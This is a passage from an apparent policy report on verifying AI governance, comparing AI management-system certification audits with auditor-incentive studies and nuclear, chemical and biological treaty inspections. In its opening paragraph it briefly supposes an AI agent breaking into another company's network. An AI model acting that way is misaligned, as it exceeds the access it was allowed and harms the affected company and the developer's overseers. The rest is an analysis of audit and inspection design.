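The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditors read the company's documents to learn about its AI policy, its risk assessment and the controls it has chosen. In the second, they check that the management system works in practice and that the company follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. They interview staff, observe work and sample records. Every auditor needs some knowledge of AI. As a group, they must also be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system responsible. For example, if the company's AI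 agent had broken into another company's network, the auditors could ask which procedure had failed.

A certificate seldom covers a whole company. CEPA notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have certificates for parts of their AI operations. The boundaries appear in the company's list of chosen controls, called the "statement of applicability". ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to check that the scope includes all the significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, so a company cannot omit an inconvenient step, but it can choose which part of its business to certify. A developer might certify the division that sells a model to businesses while the research group that tests unreleased agents stays outside the scope. A customer would have to read the scope on the certificate, and probably the statement of applicability too, to learn what was left out.

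Even a certificate for the whole company would reveal little about the dangers of a particular model, because the audit compares a developer with its own procedures and risk criteria. The certificate must state that it does not authorise the company to label products, processes or services. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment of a model should disclose, including the system tested, the tools it could use, the methods evaluators used to draw out its capabilities and the checks they made on the results. An auditor can certify a management system without producing any of this information.

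The auditors' access is also limited. Before the audit, the certifier asks the company which information is too sensitive to show, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that information. If it can't, the audit cannot go ahead until the company grants suitable access. This is a sensible safeguard, but the certifier has a financial incentive to proceed, because it earns nothing from an audit that does not happen. The company also knows when the auditors are coming, because the rules require the two sides to agree the dates in advance.

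If the evidence suggests an immediate and significant risk, such as a threat to safety, the lead auditor must report it to the company and, if possible, to the certifier. The rules contain no general duty to warn the public or a government. Outsiders can receive information about the company only if it consents or if the law or a contract requires disclosure. In most cases, an auditor who found that a laboratory's containment did not work would therefore tell only the laboratory and, if possible, the certifier.

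### When the company pays its own auditor

The certification rules limit some conflicts of interest. A certifier may not consult for the companies it certifies or carry out their internal audits. ISO/IEC 42006 extends the ban to advice on AI management, information security, data protection and risk management. An employee who has advised a company should normally wait two years before auditing it. But the rules let a company choose and pay its auditor, who may lose a client by reporting too many problems.

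*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the effect of this conflict in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measured emissions during three visits a year and sent a report to the regulator. Under the system's strict rules, an audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for filing false reports. But plants told the researchers that they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

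The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half the plants, chosen at random, under a new system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced return visits to check a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

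Under the old system, 29 per cent of the audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were only just below it, presumably because much lower ones would have raised suspicion. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

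About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the other group, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The regulator's powers probably explain much of this moderate improvement. Gujarat's pollution board could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it kept its harshest penalties for the worst readings. Because the board received the audit results, more truthful audits gave plants a reason to clean up.

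The experiment tested the reforms together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed, though the researchers did find non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries, but they name ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, as another system in which firms choose and pay their auditors. Return checks would be harder to apply to AI audits. The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again ten days later, but a second team cannot easily repeat an auditor's judgement that a company's risk process is adequate. Return checks would work better for specific containment requirements.

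### Silicone that the auditors did not see

Better incentives may not help if auditors look in the wrong place. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received its implants before they left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved PIP's quality system under EU medical device law. The certificate was legally required for sale, but PIP still paid for the audits and knew when the auditors would arrive. Its staff hid the unapproved gel before the visits. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually frequent ruptures.

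TÜV Rheinland maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not to test the implants. In July 2015 a French appeals court overturned a 2013 ruling and accepted that the company had fulfilled its obligations, according to DW's *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants* (2015). In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to examine products and could rely on the manufacturer's data, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017). However, they had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply.

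In February 2021 a French appeals court in Aix-en-Provence ruled that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed such a warning sign in PIP's own records, which showed that PIP had made far more implants than it could have filled with the gel it bought from its only authorised supplier. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) describes the case, which involved more than 13,000 women. The auditors could have compared the two figures without opening any implants. Three months later the Paris appeals court dismissed many other claims, including those of all the women who had received their implants before September 2006, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). Thirteen women won an average of €16,555 in February 2023, as Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reported. France's highest civil court was still ruling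 on appeals that May, 13 years after the implants left the market.

Liability eventually cost the certifier money, which gives other certifiers a reason to be careful. But the judgments were slow and contradictory, which makes liability a weak deterrent, and the women had to prove what an auditor should have seen years earlier. The EU later made a more practical change by requiring certifiers of medical devices to visit manufacturers unannounced. ISO/IEC 42006 has no similar requirement in its rules on planning audits.

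### Do firms that join behave better?

Research on the chemical industry suggests that promises without outside checks achieve little. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care, with codes on topics including pollution prevention and plant safety. From 1989, the industry's trade association required its members to take part. In its early years the programme did not require outside audits and relied mainly on members to put pressure on each other.

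*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other American chemical firms, using the toxic emissions that factories reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. It adjusted for chemical toxicity, factory size and type of production. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some estimates suggested they improved more slowly. Members also tended to pollute more than comparable firms to begin with. A company with a poor record had the most to gain from the programme's reputation and could benefit from it without changing much.

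Certification with outside audits has a better record. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that those with ISO 14001 certificates reduced their emissions more than those without. In a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, Levine and Toffel (2010) compared those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar companies that did not. The adopters were more likely to survive and grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

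Both studies are harder to interpret because companies choose whether to seek certification. Well-run companies may be more likely to apply, and they might have improved anyway. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in their data, but not for every difference in how carefully companies are managed. The Gujarat experiment offers stronger evidence because the researchers assigned plants at random. The two certification studies are still some evidence that certification is more than paperwork. A company that must write down its procedures and defend them to an outsider every year may well find problems it is happy to fix, particularly when fixing them also saves money.

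Certification works less well for problems that a company would prefer to keep quiet or would lose money by fixing. Auditors have detailed rules to work from and a contractual right to see evidence, and they produce formal findings tied to specific requirements. They are reasonably good at detecting a missing risk assessment or an untrained employee. They are less likely to detect something a company conceals, because they work from samples, arrange their visits in advance and depend on the company for their fee. The greatest weakness is that the penalty is usually the loss of a certificate the company chose to obtain, which may matter little if few of its customers demand one.

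Assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally and making surprise checks could make detection more reliable, and the small number of frontier developers would keep the cost manageable. But a laboratory with a voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could give it up if its auditor became stricter. Gujarat's plants could not legally opt out when their auditors became stricter, because a court order required the audits and the penalty for not filing one was closure.

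## How do treaty inspectors check whether states comply?

Companies seeking an ISO certificate choose and pay their own auditors, but nuclear plants do not choose or pay their international inspectors. The inspectors work for the IAEA, which governments fund jointly, and they enter under an agreement between the agency and the plant's government. That agreement normally follows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check. Each of these states must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement covering all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The terms come from a model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

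Governments keep some control over the visits. They can turn down individual inspectors and send officials to accompany the rest. Inspectors may not operate a plant's equipment or give orders to its staff. If a government keeps refusing inspectors, the agency's head can take the matter to the Board of Governors, which is made up of 35 member states.

Safeguards have a narrow aim. Under the model text, inspectors try to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in good time, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. They do not judge whether a reactor is safe. A state may even take material out of safeguards for a military purpose other than weapons, such as fuelling a submarine, once it has made an arrangement with the agency.

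### From declaration to inspection

A state must first report all the nuclear material covered by its agreement, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It must also send the agency design information for each plant as early as possible before nuclear material arrives. Inspectors may visit to check that the plant matches this information. The agency cannot plan its later checks properly if a state withholds both the design information and access to the plant, as Iran did with an enrichment plant, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

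The agency uses the design information to divide a plant into "material balance areas", zones where everything that enters, leaves or stays can be measured. The operator keeps records for each area for at least five years. Its measurements must meet the latest international standards or be equally good, so treaty inspectors also depend on technical standards. The government reports every change in stock within 30 days of the end of the month. From time to time the operator stops to count and measure everything present, and a full balance is due within 30 days.

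States' reports to the IAEA contained almost a million accounting entries in 2014, according to IAEA (2015). Inspectors can check some of these entries against each other. If a fuel factory ships uranium to a reactor in another country, both governments report the transfer, so a false figure from one will not match the other's.

Inspectors then visit the plant to check the reports against its records, and those records against the material. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples for analysis. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice for plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium and a week for most others, but they may make some routine inspections without warning. Under the model text, inspectors on routine visits may see only the records and the "strategic points" that the agency and the state have agreed on in advance. A small site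 receives at most one routine inspection a year.

The IAEA cannot keep an inspector in every storeroom, so it uses seals and cameras between visits. Once an inspector has counted the fuel in a container and sealed it, the next inspector can check the seal instead of counting again. Seals are meant to show tampering, not to keep anyone out, so they are only as strong as that requires. An older IAEA paper lists other devices that detect movement, radiation or a change in a reactor's power. In 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

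The model text also protects commercial secrets. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and it may not pass on what it learns, apart from limited reports to its Board. A state can keep especially sensitive drawings on its own premises and let inspectors read them there. If one step of a process is secret, the state can ask for a separate balance area around it, so that inspectors measure what goes in and out without seeing the machinery.

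### How much material, and how soon?

Inspectors need to know how much missing nuclear material matters. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, after allowing for manufacturing losses. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb.

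Some critics consider these amounts too high. The Nagasaki bomb of 1945 contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and a skilled designer could use less. Lower amounts would be safer but would require more inspections and more accurate measurements, so the present ones are a compromise between the amount needed for a bomb and the amount inspectors can detect.

The agency also sets itself deadlines, called timeliness goals, based on how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon parts. For separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the goal is to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month. The deadline is usually three months for spent reactor fuel, because a state would first have to extract the plutonium, and a year for low-enriched uranium. When the agency misses a goal, it can no longer vouch for the material with the usual confidence, though the state has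 not necessarily cheated. The agency stopped verification in Iran when military attacks began in June 2025 (IAEA, 2026). By 30 July it was reminding Iran that a check on its highly enriched uranium was overdue (IAEA, 2025).

### A material balance with numbers

To see whether material is missing, accountants add what a plant received to its opening stock, then subtract what it shipped and what it still has. The remainder is "material unaccounted for". Suppose a plant extracts plutonium from spent fuel and handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. The figures below are invented for illustration.

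| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 300 |
| Plus receipts | 8,000 |
| Minus shipments | 7,900 |
| Minus closing stock | 370 |
| Material unaccounted for | 30 |

The missing 30 kg is nearly four significant quantities, but it may be only measurement error. Plutonium in such a plant is dissolved in acid, stuck to the inside of pipes and mixed with waste, so nobody can measure it exactly. If the measurements are uncertain by 1 per cent of the year's throughput, that uncertainty amounts to 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity. For the same reason, a balance of zero would not prove that no plutonium had been taken, because a measurement error can hide a theft.

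Detecting a theft is harder than the comparison of 80 kg with 8 kg suggests. If the 80 kg is one standard deviation and the agency will tolerate a false alarm in one year out of 20, it must ignore any shortfall below about 132 kg. A thief who took 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent. The agency would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the theft only if the thief took at least roughly 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

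Real plants have had this problem. In 2003 Japan reported that its Tokai reprocessing plant had a shortfall of 206 kg of plutonium after about 25 years of operation. Japan later cut the figure to 59 kg after recalculating how much had gone into waste or decayed. The IAEA did not conclude that anyone had diverted plutonium, but the accounts alone could not have ruled out diversion.

More frequent balances help. In a month the illustrative plant handles about 667 kg, and 1 per cent of that is 6.7 kg, slightly less than a significant quantity. This assumes the plant can also measure the stock in its tanks accurately every month, which is difficult while the plant is running. If a scale always reads slightly high, the error recurs every month and does not cancel out.

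Other measures detect the removal of plutonium directly, without relying on someone noticing that it is missing. Cameras and radiation detectors monitor the routes by which it could leave. Instruments track the level and density of liquid in the tanks, and seals protect finished material in the store. Inspectors check the pipework during construction, before concrete and radiation make it inaccessible, because plutonium could leave undetected through an exit they don't know about. Inspectors can also be present almost continuously. The IAEA's model text limits inspections of such a plant to 30 inspector-days a year multiplied by the square root of its throughput in kilograms. That comes to almost 2,700 inspector-days a year, enough for seven inspectors every day.

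These measures make a diversion much riskier than the accounts alone would. The plant is still harder to verify than a reactor, where the fuel comes in numbered assemblies that an inspector can count. Inspectors also still need the accounts to establish how much material the cameras and seals are supposed to protect.

### Looking for what a state has not declared

A state that wants a bomb can avoid all these checks by building a second, secret plant. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been doing so while under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA has acknowledged that the system had until then focused mainly on what states declared. Existing agreements gave the agency some power to look beyond those declarations, but it needed new legal authority to do more.

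The Board approved that authority in May 1997 as the Model Additional Protocol, or INFCIRC/540. A state that adopts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, research related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the manufacture of parts for enrichment centrifuges and exports of specialised equipment. A secret plant needs uranium, machines and trained people, and the wider declaration lets the agency look for signs of any of these that do not fit the state's account.

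The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access" to places they don't routinely visit. They may use it to check that a site has no undeclared nuclear material or to resolve an inconsistency in what the state has reported. Notice is normally at least 24 hours. It falls to two hours for a building on a nuclear site that inspectors are already visiting, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). Two hours is probably too short for a state to dismantle a row of centrifuges before inspectors arrive.

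Inspectors can wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, which look for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. These particles are hard to clean away completely and can reveal how far the uranium was enriched. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* lists this method, called environmental sampling, among those permitted. The state may still arrange the visit to protect commercial secrets or information useful to weapon makers, provided that the inspectors can answer their question.

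The agency can use complementary access only for the reasons listed in the protocol, so it has no general right to search a country. It used the power only 78 times in 2014, compared with more than 2,700 inspections and design checks that year. The protocol is also voluntary. Its measures apply only after a state brings its own protocol into force, according to the State Department's analysis of the *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. The EU (2026) regards the safeguards agreement and the protocol together as the current standard of verification, but it cannot make other countries accept the protocol.

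For states without the protocol, the agency can use an older power, the special inspection, if the information a state provides, including its explanations, is not adequate for the agency to do its job. The inspection can cover extra information and locations beyond the agreed strategic points. The agency and the state must consult first, and under the model text, inspectors obtain the extra access "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the Board can declare the inspection essential and urgent and demand it without delay. Inspectors use their routine access every day, but a special inspection of an unwilling state depends on a political fight that the agency may lose. The agency has pressed such a demand only once, with North Korea in 1993, and North Korea refused.

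The agency decides where to look by making a plan for each country. It bases the plan on a broad range of information about the country's nuclear capabilities, beyond what its inspections find, as Hiroshima for Peace describes, and by June 2022 it had approved such plans for more than 130 states. The plans direct effort to where it is most useful, but they also give the agency more discretion. Russia and some others worried that judgements about a whole country could become political. The agency responded with clarifications and promised to continue its dialogue with states (IAEA, 2014).

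### The yearly conclusion and its cost

Every year the agency uses this evidence to write a conclusion about each state. It evaluates the results of its own checks together with all the other relevant information it has, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2006*. The wording is almost the same for every country, so small differences matter. The best conclusion a state can get is that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". A weaker conclusion covers only *declared* nuclear material, because the agency has not been able to rule out a secret programme.

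The Statement for 2025 covers 190 states, and the agency reached conclusions for 179 of them. El Balad, an Egyptian news site, gives the breakdown. Of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements, 138 also had the Additional Protocol in force. The agency reached the stronger conclusion for 75 of those 138 and was still evaluating the other 63. It reached the weaker conclusion for 32 states without the protocol and reported on Iran separately. It reached no conclusion for 11 states that still have an old version of the "small quantities protocol", which exempts countries with little or no nuclear material from most checks. The IAEA says the restrictions in that version prevent it from drawing a conclusion.

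The NPT lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep nuclear weapons, so their offers to open some civilian plants to inspection are voluntary. The agency can conclude only that material at the plants it selected stayed in peaceful use or that the state withdrew it as its agreement allows.

The agency has only about 350 inspectors for the whole system, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. They spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, Nuclear Engineering International reported. In 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 sites. In 2024 it made more than 3,000 at over 1,300 sites, according to the IAEA.

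Safeguards received €131 million from the IAEA's regular budget in 2014, plus €31.8 million in extra contributions. A later IAEA fact sheet lists a regular safeguards budget of 138.6 million for 1,314 sites, or a little over €100,000 per site if that figure is also in euros. Costs vary widely between sites, since a research reactor may need one visit a year and a large reprocessing plant needs a resident team. These figures exclude what states and operators spend on their own accounting.

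### Chemical weapons and the industry that could make them

Chemical weapons inspectors have to deal with toxic chemicals that also have ordinary industrial uses. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties, therefore bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so a company may own phosgene to make plastics but not to use as a weapon. Inspectors cannot measure purpose, so the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate in The Hague, works mainly from three lists of chemicals.

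Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A state may hold no more than a tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial use, including thiodiglycol, which goes into inks and can be turned into mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large amounts, such as phosgene. The lists can fall behind new weapons. The parties added the Novichok nerve agents only in 2019, the year after an attack with one in Salisbury, England, although the treaty's ban on toxic chemicals intended for weapons already covered them.

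National laws require companies to report to their own government, which passes the information to the OPCW. A plant that makes or uses more than one tonne of thiodiglycol a year must declare it, and above ten tonnes the plant can be inspected. For most Schedule 3 chemicals, the thresholds are 30 and 200 tonnes of production. Large plants that make other organic chemicals must also be declared, because some could quickly switch to making weapons.

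At a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice and stay for up to four days. They compare the declared production with the plant's records and equipment, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. A Schedule 3 plant gets five days' notice and a one-day visit. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year for several thousand plants, so many plants can expect to go years without a visit. Random selection deters some cheating because a company does not know when its plant will be inspected.

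Chemical companies helped to design these rules and worried that inspections would reveal their recipes. One protection is that inspectors can analyse samples in a "blinded" mode, in which the software compares the sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and shows only the matches. Inspectors can then check a sample for sarin without learning what makes the company's new pesticide work. Another protection is managed access, under which a site can cover equipment, remove papers and switch off computer screens before inspectors enter a room. The site may also let inspectors choose a few buildings at random instead of opening them all. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying.

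The OPCW has been most thorough in verifying the destruction of weapons that states declared. Its inspectors watched the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. This is much weaker evidence that inspectors can find undeclared weapons, and investigators later found that Syria's declaration had been incomplete.

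### The inspection nobody has requested

Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of having undeclared weapons can request a challenge inspection anywhere in that state's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. This is a stronger tool than any in nuclear safeguards. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It can limit what inspectors see through "managed access" and delay their entry to the site for up to 108 hours after they land, but inspectors may begin watching vehicles leaving the site early in that period. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours.

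No party has ever requested a challenge inspection. The accuser would have to say publicly where it thinks the weapons are, which might reveal a spy or an intercepted message. If the inspectors found nothing, perhaps because the state had moved the evidence during those 108 hours, the accused would claim innocence and the accuser would look foolish. The accuser might also face a challenge inspection of its own military laboratories in return. Governments have had easier options, such as asking for clarification in private or, after an attack, requesting an investigation of alleged use, in which inspectors can examine victims and soil samples.

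Defenders of challenge inspections argue that they deter cheating even when nobody uses them. This is possible, but it can't be measured, and the effect presumably shrinks as states become more confident that nobody will request an inspection. The OPCW has run practice inspections, so it could probably carry out a real one. The weakness is that a government has to request the inspection, and doing so means accusing another state. IAEA inspectors' routine visits to reactors involve no accusation because they are scheduled.

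### Detecting nuclear tests from abroad

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground far beyond the country that set it off, so it can be detected without that country's permission. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, most of which are already working. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, underwater microphones pick up sound in the oceans, and other stations detect low-frequency sound in the air. A fourth group samples the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can confirm that an explosion was nuclear. A centre in Vienna analyses the data and sends them to the states that have signed the treaty.

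The network has worked well although its treaty is not in force. Forty-four named states must ratify the treaty first, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. The signatories pay for the network through a preparatory organisation. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was smaller than a kiloton and took place when many of the stations were still missing.

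States have excellent evidence about large nuclear tests, but very small ones are harder to detect. An explosion with a yield of a few kilograms in a steel chamber may leave no signal that distant instruments can distinguish from mining or minor earthquakes. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably conducting tests inconsistent with a complete ban, which Russia denied. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would allow inspectors to search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, but only after it enters into force and if at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agree. For now, states have no agreed way to settle disputes about very small tests.

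### Biological weapons have no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no verification regime. It has no inspectorate, no compulsory declarations and no routine right to enter a laboratory. The Soviet Union, one of its three depositary governments, violated it by running an enormous secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted the programme only in 1992.

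Compliance is difficult to verify in biology partly because small amounts matter so much. Eight kilograms of plutonium will not grow, but a few bacteria can multiply to fill a tank in days, so comparing what went in with what came out would be meaningless. A state could also destroy its stock before an inspection and grow it again afterwards. The same tank can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and research on defence against a disease may require the pathogen itself. There are also far more biological laboratories than nuclear plants, and many could do some work relevant to weapons.

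Negotiators nevertheless spent more than six years on a protocol with declarations and visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would endanger trade secrets and biodefence work without catching cheats. Supporters replied that declarations and visits would at least make a large programme harder to hide. Their argument fits the Soviet programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at many sites. The same measures would have been much less likely to find a small team in a single building.

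Governments have since exchanged information each year, but many send nothing and nobody checks what the others send. The UN Secretary-General can order an investigation of a suspected biological attack, but only after it has happened. In December 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, including its provisions on compliance and verification. The group aimed to finish by the end of 2025 but had not agreed on a verification mechanism by then. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

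### What makes a treaty verifiable

Nuclear inspectors can count kilograms of plutonium, which lets them decide how accurate a measurement must be, how often to visit and how large a discrepancy to pursue, even when the answer is uncomfortable, as in the reprocessing plant. Inspectors under the chemical treaty use tonnages and lists of chemicals, but they mostly have to judge for themselves what the chemicals are for. For biological weapons, nobody has found a quantity that separates a threatening laboratory from a harmless one. Proposals to verify AI often use training compute as the unit of measurement.

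When a treaty requires states to declare their sites, inspectors can compare the declarations with what they see, and hiding a site is itself a violation. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement breaches it by hiding an enrichment plant, whatever the plant is used for, so inspectors who find one do not have to prove that the state wanted a bomb. An undeclared biology laboratory does not in itself breach the Biological Weapons Convention, so an accuser would have to prove what its owners intended.

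Access works best when the parties settle the details long before any suspicion arises. The IAEA's routine inspections have agreed places, notice periods and methods, and a plant manager loses nothing by letting the inspectors in. Special and challenge inspections formally give inspectors broader access, but they depend on a decision to confront a particular government. That is why the IAEA has seldom insisted on a special inspection and no state has requested a challenge inspection. The test-ban network can detect large explosions with instruments outside the country concerned, so it does not need access to that country.

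Inspectors gained access partly by protecting the secrets of the sites they inspected. Germany and Japan worried in the 1960s that nuclear inspectors might pass industrial secrets to competitors in the nuclear-weapon states, and chemical companies had the same fear 30 years later. Measuring the inputs and outputs of a closed process, or showing inspectors only the matches in a chemical library, eased much of this concern. These methods worked because inspectors needed to answer only a narrow question, such as how much plutonium came out or whether sarin was present. In biodefence, the evidence inspectors need is often itself secret, because the details that would show whether research is defensive may also reveal which diseases a country cannot defend itself against.

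## What follows when treaty inspectors find a violation?

When inspectors report that a state may have broken a nuclear or chemical weapons treaty, other governments decide whether to call it a violation and how to respond. Those governments also want to protect allies and keep negotiations going, so a finding has led to heavy sanctions against one state and no action against another.

### From the inspectors' report to the Security Council

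Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, the agency's founding treaty, sets out the procedure for nuclear violations. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds that the state has not complied, it must tell the state to correct the violation at once. It must also report the non-compliance to all the agency's members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board decides by a simple majority of the members voting, and no member has a veto.

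The agency's own penalties are mild. If the state does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board can cut the technical assistance it receives and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference, where every member has a vote, can suspend the state's membership rights by a two-thirds majority if the Board recommends it. These measures might have worried a country that depended on the agency for nuclear supplies, but they matter little to one that builds its own plants.

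The Security Council has much greater powers. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can impose sanctions that every UN member must apply, and it can authorise force. A resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. The permanent members are the five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons. Each can therefore protect itself or an ally from UN sanctions.

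The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* explains that the steps before a case reaches the Security Council are automatic in theory, because the Statute uses "shall" for each one. In practice the Board has some discretion, since the Statute does not define how serious a breach must be. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched a little uranium and separated a little plutonium without telling the agency. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance.

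The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) counted six cases of non-compliance up to June 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania and Libya had admitted to past violations and were cooperating, so the IAEA's Board of Governors reported them to the Security Council only for its information. In 2011 the Board reported Syria over a reactor that Israel had bombed four years earlier, and the Security Council did nothing.

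The IAEA's Board of Governors can refer a state to the Security Council without proving that it diverted material to a bomb. The Board's April 1993 resolution on North Korea found non-compliance and added that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Under the safeguards agreement, the agency's inability to verify this is a separate ground for referral. Without that ground, a state could escape a finding by keeping inspectors away from the evidence.

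### The route for chemical weapons

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII*, the OPCW's staff report any doubts they cannot resolve to the 41-member Executive Council. The Council consults the state concerned and can ask it to correct the problem by a deadline. It can also take the matter to the Conference of the States Parties or, if the case is especially grave and urgent, directly to the UN.

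The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XII* then lets the Conference suspend some of the state's rights under the treaty if the state misses the Council's deadline and the Council recommends suspension. If a banned activity could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the Conference can recommend that the parties take collective measures, such as sanctions. It must bring particularly grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. Only the Security Council can make sanctions binding, and its permanent members can veto them.

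No member state has a veto within the OPCW, but its majorities are harder to reach than the IAEA Board's. The Executive Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The Conference must first spend 24 hours seeking consensus. If that fails, it needs two-thirds of those present and voting, so abstentions don't count.

The Conference cannot expel a party, so a state found in violation must still admit inspectors unless it withdraws. A state can withdraw from the convention with 90 days' notice and from the NPT with three months' notice. Under both treaties, it must claim that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

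### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1992. The inspectors soon found that its declared plutonium did not match its nuclear waste, which suggested that it had made more than it declared. The agency asked to visit two sites that seemed to be waste stores. North Korea refused, saying they were military buildings. In February 1993 the Director General demanded a special inspection, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), and in March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.

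The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April. The Council voted 13–0 in May to invite North Korea to meet its obligations, with China and Pakistan abstaining, according to a United Nations account. It imposed no sanctions. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

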